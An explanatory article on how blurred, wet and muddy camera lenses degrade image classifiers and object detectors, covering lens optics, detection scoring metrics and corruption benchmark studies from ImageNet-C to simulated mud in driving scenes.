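# Blurred and Dirty Camera Lenses: How They Degrade Image Recognition and What That Means for Safety

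## How blur and dirt change a camera image, and how the damage is measured

Software uses camera images to steer cars, guard buildings and check patients. Camera lenses go out of focus and collect water, mud, dust and grease, which makes image recognition, the task of identifying what a picture contains, harder. The effect is sometimes slight and sometimes so bad that the software misses a person standing in the road. A reversing camera above a number plate may stay dirty until someone next washes the car, and the software keeps producing results from its images in the meantime.

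An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture, such as "stop sign" or "dog". Researchers usually score it by accuracy, the share of pictures that get the right label. A detector finds the objects in a picture and gives each one a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A car needs a detector to brake for pedestrians because it must locate them.

Engineers train both sorts of model on large sets of labelled pictures. A distribution shift is a difference between the training pictures and those the model processes in use, for example when the training pictures were taken through clean lenses and the lens on the road is muddy. Augmentation means training on altered copies of pictures (flipped, cropped, darkened, artificially blurred) to make the model less sensitive to such changes.

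### Faults of the lens, and things that resemble them

*RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2023) examines how each component of a car's front camera can fail and how the failure affects the image. It lists 26 failures, 14 of which involve the lens. Some have indirect causes, such as heat that evaporates the lubricant in the focusing mechanism, or a broken vibration damper, which makes images look out of focus. Dirt can also settle on the inner lenses, which take longer to clean and sometimes need a specialist.

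The faults that matter here differ in what they do to light:

| Fault | What happens to the light | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | Light from one point spreads over a disc of pixels | General softness |
| Motion blur | The camera or the object moves during the exposure | Streaks along the direction of movement |
| Smudge | A thin film, such as a fingerprint, scatters light | A pale haze with the scene still visible |
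| Water drops | Each drop bends light as a small extra lens would | Warped or smeared patches |
| Condensation | Many tiny droplets scatter light | Fog over the view, halos around lamps |
| Mud or thick dust | The material blocks light | Dark patches with soft edges |
| Scratches and cracks | Damaged glass deflects and scatters light | Lines or more complicated patterns |

Soiling means material on the lens or its cover glass. Opaque soiling, typically mud or dust, blocks light from part of the scene. Transparent soiling, typically water or grease, lets the light through but bends or scatters it.

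*WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) contains pictures from four wide-angle cameras around a car, with 5,000 frames set aside for recognising a soiled lens. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) examines the labels people give such frames: clear, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque. The original rule separated "transparent" from "semi-transparent" by whether a person could still recognise an object through the blur, which two people can easily disagree about. The revised rule is based on whether lines keep their shape. It also counts a water drop as opaque if the drop distorts the view so much that nobody can see through it, even though the drop may let nearly all the light through. A figure for "opaque soiling" can therefore include water in one study and only mud in another.

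Engineers also disagree about how to classify dirt. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort faults by origin. They count a damaged lens as a hardware fault, which falls under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Rain or dirt from outside falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough for the conditions. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) uses four headings (variation in manufacture, change over time, usage and environment) and puts both scratches and accumulated contaminants under usage. The choice of heading can determine which safety analysis has to cover dirt.

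A camera can also have several faults at once. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* lists 30 sources of disturbance and tests two of them, obstruction and windscreen distortion, separately and together. The combined loss in performance was not simply the sum of the separate losses, so a combination such as a muddy lens behind a warped windscreen needs its own test.

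Weather in the scene and water on the lens affect an image differently, though a rainy day brings both. Falling rain makes streaks that change from frame to frame, while a drop on the lens stays in place until it slides off, dries or is wiped away. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) computes the brightness of each rain streak from the fact that a falling drop refracts 94 per cent of the light from its field of view and reflects 6 per cent of the light from its surroundings. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while condensation on the lens obscures both equally.

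A parked van that hides a child is not a lens fault either, since the camera has recorded the scene correctly. A deliberate attack, in which someone designs a sticker or a pattern of altered pixels to mislead a particular model, is also not a lens fault. Ceccarelli and Secci likewise distinguish accidental damage from attacks. Because attacks are designed to exploit a model's weak points, their results are a poor guide to how often ordinary dirt causes an error.

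### Blur and the loss of fine detail

A perfect lens would put the light of a distant street lamp on a single pixel. A real lens puts it on a small patch, and the shape of that patch is the point spread function, or PSF. Every point in the scene produces such a patch, with a brightness to match the point, and the patches overlap and add up. The name for this operation is convolution:

blurred(x, y) = Σ PSF(u, v) × scene(x − u, y − v), summed over all offsets (u, v)

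The PSF's values add up to 1, so blur moves light about without adding or removing any.

Striped patterns show how much detail survives. Let f be the number of cycles per pixel, where one cycle is a dark stripe plus a light one. Broad stripes come through almost unharmed, and narrow ones run together into grey. If the PSF is a Gaussian (a bell-shaped patch) with a width of s pixels, measured as its standard deviation, the share of contrast that survives is

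contrast(f) = exp(−2π²s²f²)

The modulation transfer function (MTF) is the curve of surviving contrast against fineness of detail, and MTF50 is the value of f at which half the contrast remains. Setting the formula equal to one half and solving for f gives √(ln 2 / 2π²) / s, or about 0.187/s cycles per pixel, so doubling the blur halves MTF50.

An object's size in the image is the focal length times its real size divided by its distance. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, 100 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, therefore appears 17 pixels tall and 5 pixels wide. Blurring the image with s = 2 lowers MTF50 to 0.094 cycles per pixel, or one cycle every 10.7 pixels, so the pedestrian is only about half a cycle wide.

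The body keeps about 79 per cent of its contrast with the background along its centre line, so it remains visible as a pale upright smear, but it loses almost all the detail that would identify it as a person. At this distance, the two legs and the gap between them form a pattern that repeats roughly every 3 pixels and, by the formula, keeps less than 0.02 per cent of its contrast. At 20 m, the pattern repeats every 15 pixels and keeps about 70 per cent. A lens fault that is a nuisance when parking can therefore be a serious problem at motorway speed.

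The Gaussian is used partly for convenience. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009) note in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders* that a flat disc is closer to the PSF of a real out-of-focus lens. A disc with a radius of 4 pixels has the same overall spread as a Gaussian with s = 2 and nearly the same MTF50, about 0.088. For finer detail, however, the disc's contrast falls to zero at about 0.15 cycles per pixel and then returns inverted, with light stripes where the dark ones should be. A Gaussian filter in an image editor therefore does not quite reproduce an out-of-focus lens, even when the two have the same MTF50.

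Motion blur varies across the picture, so a single PSF can't describe it. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing systems that build maps from camera images, computes this blur from the camera's speed and exposure time. When a camera moves forward, the picture expands from a point near its centre, and nearby things far from that point streak the most. At 100 km/h, the camera travels 28 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. With the same 1,000-pixel focal length, a post 3 m to the side smears over almost 9 pixels if it is 10 m ahead, but less than a tenth of a pixel if it is 100 m ahead. The calculation leaves out moving objects and any turning of the camera.

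Laboratories measure MTF50 by photographing a slanted edge between black and white and calculating the MTF curve from how gradually black turns to white. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Effect of Droplet Contamination on Camera Lens Surfaces* and report the loss as the MTF50 of the clean lens minus that of the contaminated lens. In their tests, real water drops cut MTF50 by up to 80 per cent.

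MTF50 does not reflect all damage to an image. The usual calculation scales the curve so that the broadest detail counts as 100 per cent, so a perfectly even veil of scattered light washes out the picture without changing MTF50. The figure also describes only the part of the picture containing the edge used to measure it, so mud in one corner does not affect an MTF50 measured at the centre.

### Dirt, and why it appears as a wide soft patch

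For dirt, Gu and colleagues use a model with two terms:

observed(x, y) = scene(x, y) × a(x, y) + c × b(x, y)

Here a is the local transmission, the share of the scene's light that gets past the dirt to each pixel. It is 1 where the glass is clean and 0 where dirt blocks all the light. The second term is light that the dirt scatters into the camera from elsewhere. The map b describes how strongly the dirt scatters light towards each pixel, and c is the total light falling on the lens, including light from beyond the edges of the picture.

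A smudge both blocks some of the light from the scene and adds scattered light. Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 0.2 and the wall behind it 0.6, so the wall is three times as bright. A film that transmits 70 per cent of the light and adds 0.2 of scattered light changes these values to 0.34 and 0.62. The wall is now less than twice as bright as the coat. The average brightness has risen, which is why people describe a greasy lens as hazy rather than dark.

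Gu and colleagues checked the model by projecting a checkerboard onto a scene and photographing it through a dirty lens, shifting the pattern slightly between pictures. A black square sends out no light, so any brightness there must come from scattering. They took each pixel's darkest value across the pictures as the scattered light, and the difference between its brightest and darkest values as the transmitted light. From these they predicted how the scene would look under plain white light, and the prediction matched a real photograph with a mean error of 0.6 per cent.

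In the model, the damage depends on the lighting as well as on the dirt. Gu and colleagues coated one lens in house dust and fingerprints, and estimated c at about 1.4 for one photograph and more than 5 for another. The coating was the same in both, but the camera received roughly four times as much scattered light in the second. A smudge that looks harmless in a test under even indoor light can therefore cause trouble outdoors. The model works less well in direct sun, because lens flare (light bouncing between the glass elements) has a strong direction that a fixed map b cannot describe. It also works less well in very uneven lighting, such as bright sky above dark bushes, and Gu and colleagues had to add a term for that case.

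Neither a nor b has sharp edges, because the camera is focused far beyond the dirt. NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) explains that the light for each pixel passes through the front glass in a cone as wide as the lens aperture (the opening that admits light). A speck blocks only the share of the cone's cross-section that it covers.

In a camera with an aperture 3 mm across and a cover glass 10 mm in front of it, light from a distant point passes through the glass as a nearly parallel bundle 3 mm across. A speck of mud 1 mm wide blocks at most (1/3)², or 11 per cent, of that bundle. The bundle touches the speck whenever their centres are less than 2 mm apart on the glass, because their radii are 1.5 and 0.5 mm. At a distance of 10 mm, 2 mm corresponds to about 11 degrees either side, so the speck dims a patch about 23 degrees wide by 11 per cent or less.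 With the 1,000-pixel focal length, the patch is about 400 pixels across, and a viewer might not notice it.

A 5 mm speck of mud is wider than the bundle, so it blocks the whole bundle when their centres are within 1 mm of each other. This happens over about 11 degrees, leaving a hole some 200 pixels wide. Partial shadow around the hole brings the total affected width to about 44 degrees. The distant pedestrian from the blur example, who is 5 pixels wide, could be completely hidden for a long time while crossing the hole.

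Making the speck five times as wide therefore turns faint dimming into total loss, so the percentage of the lens covered is a poor measure of severity by itself. Twenty-five 1 mm specks have the same area as one 5 mm speck, but spread widely over the cover glass they produce only mild, patchy dimming.

The shadow depends on the speck's distance from the lens and the size of the aperture. If the 5 mm speck sits on a windscreen 100 mm ahead of the lens, it completely blocks only about 1 degree of the view and affects less than 5 degrees in total. If the aperture shrinks to 1 mm, the 1 mm speck on the cover glass can block a whole bundle of light, so its faint patch becomes smaller and much darker. Many camera lenses narrow their apertures in bright light, so the same dirt can look worse on a sunny day. The NASA model assumes specks somewhat smaller than the cone of light, so each shadow takes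 the shape of the aperture rather than the speck. The model does not include scattered light, only darkening.

Under this model, fine detail survives at reduced contrast wherever a is above zero. The edges of the coat are still in the right place and just as sharp. Where a is zero, no information about the scene reaches the sensor, and anything software fills in is a guess based on the surroundings.

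### Why water drops behave differently

In the dirt model, each pixel shows its own point in the scene, so a pixel in the middle of the road still shows the middle of the road, though the light may be weaker and have haze added to it. A water drop, however, bends light from elsewhere in the scene into the pixel. No choice of a and b can reproduce this, because the pixel now shows a different part of the scene.

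*Waterdrop Stereo* (2016) treats each drop on a pane as a small fisheye lens. The image in a drop depends on the drop's three-dimensional shape, the camera and the distance to the surroundings. The image is also upside down, a property that *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) uses in building its collection of photographs. The glass in those photographs stood 5 to 25 cm from the camera, far enough for the camera to focus on the drops, so the inverted image is sharp and the background is blurred.

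A road camera instead focuses on the distance, with the drop perhaps a centimetre from the aperture, so the inverted view in the drop spreads into a smear. A drop 1 mm wide bends at most 11 per cent of the light for a pixel, which adds a faint false image to a nearly intact scene. A 5 mm drop bends all the light for each pixel across the central 11 degrees of the view. You's thesis on water drops in images makes a related distinction between areas of a raindrop that hide the scene completely and areas that hide it partly.

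*I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) likens a drop to a secondary lens with varying degrees of blur, and draws on earlier work that modelled a dark band around the drop's edge. Drops also run and merge. Thin layers of grease are simpler to model. In *Dirty Glass* (2007), Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues treated dust, dirt and fats on glass as one thin scattering layer, much as the dirt model does.

All this makes drops hard to simulate. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) imitates a wet lens at three strengths by smearing the image in one direction and overlaying random droplets. According to the paper, this lowers sharpness and local contrast but keeps the overall structure of the scene, whereas a real drop can put a patch of bright sky where the road should be.

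### Counting what a detector loses

Sharpness and transmission describe the picture. Measuring whether the software still finds the pedestrian also requires a rule for what counts as found. The usual rule compares the detector's box with a hand-drawn one, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. Kim and colleagues accept a detection when this ratio reaches 0.5. Ceccarelli and Secci follow KITTI, a widely used set of street pictures from Karlsruhe, which requires 0.7 for cars.

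That choice strongly affects results for small objects. If a box of 5 by 17 pixels shifts sideways by one pixel, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67, which passes the looser rule but fails the stricter one. The same pedestrian at 20 m fills 25 by 85 pixels, and a one-pixel shift leaves an overlap of 0.92. Blur makes edges uncertain by a pixel or two, so part of the loss a study reports for distant objects may come from slightly misplaced boxes.

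Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right. Suppose that a picture holds five pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes, sorted here by confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/5 | 1/1 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/5 | 2/2 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/5 | 3/4 |
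| 0.30 | yes | 4/5 | 4/5 |

A working system has to pick a threshold and ignore everything below it. At 0.5 it keeps four boxes, three of them correct, for a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.75. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it doesn't depend on picking a threshold. Each correct box adds 0.2 to recall, so the area is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.80), or 0.71. KITTI smooths the curve before averaging, which would give 0.72. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP across all classes, such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

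AP depends only on the order of the boxes. Suppose a smudge multiplies every confidence in the table by 0.6 and changes nothing else. The order stays the same, so AP is still 0.71, and a study that reports only mAP would show no harm. But a car with its threshold fixed at 0.5 now keeps only the top two boxes, and its recall drops from 0.60 to 0.40.

Averaging can also hide large losses on the objects that matter most. In a hypothetical test with 100 pedestrians, 80 are near and 20 are far away. The detector finds 78 of the near ones and 16 of the far ones through a clean lens, but only 77 and 2 through a blurred lens, so recall for distant pedestrians falls from 80 per cent to 10. If, for simplicity, every false box ranks below every correct one, AP equals recall, and AP for pedestrians falls from 0.94 to 0.79, a moderate loss. If the test has nine other classes that all hold steady at 0.85,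 mAP falls only from 0.859 to 0.844.

Blur would hurt the other classes too, so a real table would rarely show so little change. The solution is still to report results by object size or distance, and the differences can be large. In Kim and colleagues' tests with real drops, mAP for small objects fell by up to 90 per cent.

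## Experiments with digitally blurred and digitally soiled images

Researchers can simulate a blurred or dirty lens by using software to add blur or dirt to clean, labeled images. They then run the same model on both versions. The scene, lighting and labels stay the same, so any change in the model's score comes from the added fault.

### Blurred photographs and image classifiers

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, ran an early large test of this kind. They took ten photographs from each of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and tested four neural networks trained on ImageNet's training pictures. They digitally blurred each photograph with a Gaussian whose standard deviation ranged from 1 to 9 pixels. In separate tests, they added noise, lowered the contrast or compressed the file.

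All four networks lost a lot of accuracy even at moderate blur. One of them recognised a Persian cat in the clean photograph but labelled it a toy poodle after a blur of 2 pixels, the same strength as in the pedestrian example above. At 9 pixels, only patterns that repeat every 48 pixels or more keep at least half their contrast. A 48-pixel pattern repeats fewer than five times across a picture 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for such networks.

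Compression affected the networks much less. Their accuracy began to fall only when the JPEG quality setting, which runs up to 100, dropped below 10. Lower contrast also did little harm, which is weak evidence that thin, even haze on a lens would do little harm. In the individual pictures that Dodge and Karam examined, the networks' confidence in the correct class also fell as image quality got worse.

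Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this sort of experiment into a standard test called ImageNet-C. It is a corruption benchmark, a test set made by applying computed degradations to clean images, with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. Four are blurs: defocus, motion, zoom (the camera moves quickly towards the object) and frosted glass. Of the other 11, only frost imitates material on the lens. They also supply a "spatter" corruption, which imitates rain or mud on a lens, but it belongs to a separate set for checking models during development and doesn't count towards the main score.

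The benchmark's main measure is the corruption error, or CE. For one kind of corruption c it is

CE(c) = 100 × [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + … + A(c,5)]

Here E(c,s) is the share of pictures the model mislabels at strength s, and A(c,s) is the same share for AlexNet, a 2012 network used as the baseline. The mean corruption error is the average of CE over all 15 corruptions. A lower score is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

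Suppose AlexNet mislabels 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 per cent of the pictures at the five strengths, and a newer network mislabels 40, 50, 65, 80 and 90 per cent. The sums are 395 and 325, so the newer network's CE is 82. Readers can't tell from this score that the newer network makes two-thirds as many errors as AlexNet at the weakest setting and nearly as many at the strongest, where both networks are close to useless.

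The table below gives the published results for blur. The column for clean pictures uses the same scale, with AlexNet's error rate of 43.5 per cent on those pictures set to 100.

| Network | Clean pictures | Defocus | Frosted glass | Motion | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 63 | 89 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| ResNet-18 | 69 | 84 | 91 | 87 | 89 |
| ResNet-50 | 55 | 75 | 89 | 78 | 80 |

ResNet-50 makes little more than half as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures, but three-quarters as many under defocus blur and almost nine-tenths as many under frosted-glass blur. Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, because two networks that both fail on nearly every picture must score about the same. A ceiling effect can't explain why, in the same table, VGG-19 beats ResNet-18 on clean pictures but loses to it under all four blurs. A buyer who compared only their clean accuracy would have picked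 the worse of the two for a blurred lens.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative version of CE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. This measures how much accuracy a network loses rather than how often it is wrong. In the invented example, if the two networks have the clean error rates of AlexNet and ResNet-50, the relative figure is (325 − 119.5) / (395 − 217.5), or 116 per cent. The newer network therefore loses more accuracy than the older one, even though it makes fewer errors at every strength.

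In the real data, ResNet-50 similarly averaged 105 per cent on the relative measure over the 15 corruptions. From AlexNet to ResNet, networks had become more accurate on corrupted pictures mainly because they had become more accurate on all pictures. The newer ResNeXt networks did better, with ResNeXt-50 scoring 89 per cent and the larger ResNeXt-101 scoring 80.

### The same corruptions in street scenes

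Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three object-detection datasets: Pascal VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes.

They average the detector's score over all 75 combinations of corruption and strength, then divide by its score on clean pictures. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, gave these results:

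| Pictures | Clean score | Average corrupted score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The detector lost two-thirds of its score on the Cityscapes street scenes, which Michaelis and colleagues connect with the many small objects in them. The Pascal figure isn't quite comparable with the others. Pascal scoring accepts any box that overlaps the true one by at least 50 per cent, whereas COCO and Cityscapes scores are averaged over increasingly strict thresholds up to 95 per cent, so a slightly misplaced box lowers them more. COCO and Cityscapes are scored by the same rule, so scoring doesn't explain the gap between them. But they differ in more than object size, including their scenes and training images.

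All these figures average blur with noise, weather and compression. They show that a detector can be fragile in traffic, but they don't isolate the loss that an out-of-focus lens would cause.

The comparison of architectures on COCO is more informative. A detector has a backbone, which extracts visual features from the picture, and a head, which turns those features into boxes and classes. When Michaelis and colleagues used stronger backbones, the share of the clean-image score that remained on corrupted images rose from 50 to 57 per cent. The loss in points barely changed, from 18.1 for the weakest of the four backbones to 17.9 for the strongest. A fixed loss is a smaller fraction of a larger score, so the higher percentage reflects better performance on clean pictures more than resistance to corruption. More sophisticated heads left the share at about 50 per cent, presumably because a head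 can't recover detail that the backbone failed to extract.

Michaelis and colleagues report that blur is the one exception to this fixed penalty. With the other corruptions, a better backbone gained about as many points on corrupted pictures as on clean ones, but its gain on clean pictures did not carry over one for one to blurred pictures.

### Texture, fine detail and the size of objects

Dodge and Karam tentatively suggested that blur harms recognition because it removes texture, which the networks may rely on to identify things. A network that recognises a cat mostly by its fur has little information left once blur smooths the fur, even if a person can still easily see the cat's outline.

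They also compared the internal responses of one network, VGG-16, to the cat photograph with and without blur. The first layer, which responds to simple local patterns, changed only slightly, but these small changes grew through later layers, and the responses of the last convolutional layer were very different. This plausibly explains how slight blur produces a completely wrong label, but the evidence comes from a single photograph.

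Stylised training gives a better test of the texture explanation. Software repaints each training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the outlines but replaces the original texture with an irrelevant one. A network trained on such pictures has to rely more on shape. If reliance on texture causes the losses, this training should reduce them. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding stylised pictures lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, and Michaelis and colleagues found substantial gains for detectors as well.

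I would not treat this as proof.

The gains extended to noise and weather, so the repainted pictures may help partly by adding variety to the training set. The JPEG result also counts against the idea that blur does harm only by removing texture. Compression removes a lot of faint fine detail, yet recognition held up until the quality was very low. Strong edges survive compression much better than they survive blur, so the networks may depend on sharp edges as much as on texture.

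Another explanation is that the damage depends on the width of the blur relative to the width of the object. Blur removes high frequencies, the patterns that repeat every few pixels, and a small object consists mostly of these. The pedestrian 5 pixels wide in the earlier example became a smear under a blur that would leave a nearby pedestrian recognisable.

Each explanation covers cases that the other does not. ImageNet labels usually describe the dominant object in the photograph, so small size can't explain why the cat was classified as a poodle. With a distant pedestrian, texture and outline disappear together, so even a detector that relied entirely on shape would fail. Stylised training could therefore help a lot with large, nearby objects but very little with the distant ones that matter at high speed.

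### Blur before and after resizing

Most models accept pictures of one fixed size, so software shrinks the camera's picture first. A lens blurs the picture before this step, while many digital tests add blur after it. If a camera records frames 1,920 pixels wide and the detector accepts pictures 640 pixels wide, a lens blur of 3 pixels shrinks to 1 pixel. A tester who adds 3 pixels of blur after resizing therefore gives the detector a picture three times as blurred, even though both blurs are described as "3 pixels".

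Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, ran both tests on pictures of single cells in tissue from 303 patients with colorectal cancer. The pictures that the models classify are only 40 pixels square. To make the tests comparable, the researchers scaled the earlier blur by the ratio of the two picture sizes:

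σ before resizing = σ after resizing × original size / resized size

The table gives the results for three models. The ResNet used here is a small convolutional network, which builds its description of a picture from local patterns. CustomViT is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into squares and compares them all with one another. UNI is a much larger model that other researchers had trained on other images, including pathology images. Kagiyama and colleagues adapted it to this task. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each type of cell and averages over the types. Blur is measured in pixels of the resized picture.

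| Model | Clean | 0.8, before | 0.8, after | 1.6, before | 1.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.528 | 0.435 | 0.445 |
| CustomViT | 0.917 | 0.839 | 0.843 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| UNI | 0.780 | 0.676 | 0.673 | 0.469 | 0.465 |

With the strengths matched, blurring before or after resizing made very little difference, so the order matters mainly because resizing changes the scale of the blur. If a study leaves out the correction for scale, or doesn't say at which stage it added the blur, readers can't translate its blur strength into a lens fault. Both versions are still software blur. Kagiyama and colleagues describe blurring before resizing as an approximation of optical defocus, but they did not defocus a microscope to check it.

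Scores barely changed up to a blur of 0.4 pixels but fell quickly from 0.8, and the formula for Gaussian blur suggests why. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold repeats every 2 pixels, or 0.5 cycles per pixel. A blur of 0.4 pixels has an MTF50 of 0.47 cycles per pixel, so it preserves more than half the contrast of almost all the detail an image can contain. MTF50 drops to 0.23 at a blur of 0.8 pixels and to 0.12 at 1.6. Scores therefore start to fall roughly where blur starts to remove detail already in the image, as the frequency explanation would predict. At 0.1 pixels, a Gaussian puts practically all its weight on the central pixel, which is why blurring at that strength after resizing changed no score.

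CustomViT lost the most at the strongest blur setting, 0.34 points against ResNet's 0.12. It still scored higher on heavily blurred cells (0.580) than ResNet did on clean ones (0.554), so its larger drop does not make ResNet the safer choice. But its lead over ResNet shrank from 0.36 to 0.15, probably because it had made better use of the fine detail that blur removes. ResNet-50 similarly lost most of its advantage over AlexNet behind frosted glass.

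### A test of vision-language models

Some newer systems describe pictures in sentences or answer questions about them. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested two that are small enough for phones, robots and vehicles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), stored in a compressed 4-bit form. SmolVLM2-500M has about half a billion, stored at higher precision. Erol blurred 100 pictures on which both models had answered correctly, and both were still correct on 97 of them.

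Erol's test used mild blur, so a loss of 3 points is weak evidence of great progress since 2016. Erol set the Gaussian's standard deviation to 2 pixels but computed it on a grid of 5 by 5 pixels, which cuts off everything more than 2 pixels from the centre and reduces the actual standard deviation to about 1.3 pixels. The pictures come from COCO, whose photographs are typically about 640 pixels wide, so the blur spans about 0.2 per cent of the width, compared with 4 per cent for the strongest blur in the cell study. The two studies from 2026 therefore don't conflict, and neither shows whether newer architectures in general remain vulnerable to blur.

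The scoring was also lenient. A caption counted as correct if it shared at least one content word of three or more letters with the reference caption, so a bad description of a blurred picture could still pass. With only 100 pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for each loss runs from 0 to 7 points.

Erol then ran two more models on the same pictures. The 7-billion-parameter model without 4-bit compression scored 97 both before and after blurring, while a 3-billion-parameter version fell from 81 to 77. He cautiously takes these results as signs that compression makes a model more sensitive to blur and that larger models are less affected.

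The way he chose the pictures weakens both comparisons. It guaranteed that the two original models started at 100 per cent, so blur could only lower their scores. The other two started with some wrong answers, and blur could have corrected a few by luck. Several answers may therefore have changed even where the score stayed at 97. Erol cites stronger evidence on architecture from Tu and colleagues, who tested 84 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. They found that the design of the image encoder strongly affects sensitivity to blur.

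### Simulated mud in six traffic scenes

Unlike blur, which affects the whole picture, mud hides parts of it. In *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination*, Csikor and Hollósi (2026) used aiSim, a commercial driving simulator, to measure how this affects object detectors. They generated six scenes: a car park, a suburban roundabout, a city-centre street, a main road in heavy snow, and a residential street both dry and in rain. The study uses "clean" to mean a clean lens, even in the snow and rain scenes.

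Together the scenes contain 7,288 clean frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels. The simulator produced ten muddy versions of every frame, each with more mud than the last, for about 72,880 muddy frames. The mud forms irregular patches that range from thin smears, which mainly lower contrast, to areas that hide the scene completely.

To measure how dirty a frame was, Csikor and Hollósi converted the clean and muddy versions to greyscale and counted the pixels whose brightness differed by more than a set threshold. The share of such pixels is the frame's "dirtiness", which was 11 per cent in one of their example frames and 16 per cent in another. The measure depends on the scene as well as on the mud. A dark splash over a bright sky changes the brightness a lot, while the same splash over dark asphalt may change it too little to be counted.

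The researchers tested six families of detector: YOLOv8, YOLO-World, YOLO-NAS, YOLO11, YOLO12 and RT-DETR, each in several sizes. All were trained on real photographs from COCO, with no further training. The detectors therefore faced two distribution shifts at once, from photographs to computer graphics and from clean images to muddy ones. Comparing each muddy score with the clean score for the same simulated scene removes much of the effect of the graphics, but perhaps not all of it, because a detector that already has low confidence in a computer-generated pedestrian may miss it when there is less mud on the image.

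The comparison used four scores: recall, mAP50 (with the looser overlap rule of the Pascal score), mAP50–95 (with the stricter COCO average) and F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

Mud lowered all four scores in every family. The written results rank the losses instead of putting figures on them:

| Score | Smallest versions | Larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| mAP50 | Largest losses in most families | Much smaller losses for YOLO11 and YOLO12; little change with size for YOLO-World and RT-DETR |
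| mAP50–95 | Largest losses | Similar, reduced losses for YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO12; slightly smaller for YOLO-NAS; almost no change with size for RT-DETR |
| Recall | Substantial losses | Smaller losses, except that the largest YOLO-World lost more |

The smallest versions are the most likely to run on cheap hardware in a vehicle, and they had seemed good enough on clean images. Medium-sized versions kept most of their performance, and the largest did little better. This partly agrees with the ImageNet-C results. More capacity helps, but a larger network still can't detect a pedestrian who is completely hidden by mud on the lens.

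Csikor and Hollósi also combine the four scores into a Robustness Index, which is 1 minus the average proportional loss. If mud cut F1 by 10 per cent, mAP50 by 20, mAP50–95 by 30 and recall by 20, the average loss would be 20 per cent and the index 0.80. The index is a convenient summary, but it has no obvious physical meaning because it counts recall both by itself and as part of F1, and counts mAP twice. It also doesn't show which objects were lost.

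YOLO11 had the highest family average at nearly every level of mud, even though its smallest version was among the least robust models in the study. YOLO-NAS did well at moderate model sizes. RT-DETR was also robust, but even its smaller versions are large. The ranking of the families depends on which model sizes are averaged, so the small differences between families deserve less attention than the consistent weakness of the smallest models.

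### Mud near the centre of the picture

The index fell as the mud increased, but not smoothly. Several families dropped sharply at about 12 per cent dirtiness and did better at slightly higher levels. Csikor and Hollósi suspected that the position of the mud was responsible, and devised a Center Concentration Index to check:

CCI = Σ D(x, y) × w(x, y) / Σ w(x, y)

D is 1 where a pixel is dirty and 0 elsewhere. The weight w is a Gaussian that is highest at the centre of the image, so mud there counts more than mud at the edge. The CCI peaked at about 12 per cent dirtiness, the same level at which the detectors did badly.

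This makes sense for a road camera because the road ahead usually converges near the middle of the picture, where distant vehicles and pedestrians cluster and are small enough for one patch to hide them completely. A splash in a top corner may cover only sky. An earlier simulation by Son and colleagues (2023), which Csikor and Hollósi cite, varied the colour and extent of a lens blockage and found that extent mattered most, but extent alone now seems insufficient to predict the damage.

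Csikor and Hollósi go further and attribute the drop to mud in the middle of the picture, but one coinciding peak is not enough evidence for that. The simulator placed the mud at random, so its amount and position changed together from level to level. A direct test, which would be easy in a simulator, would move the same patch of mud across the picture and leave everything else unchanged.

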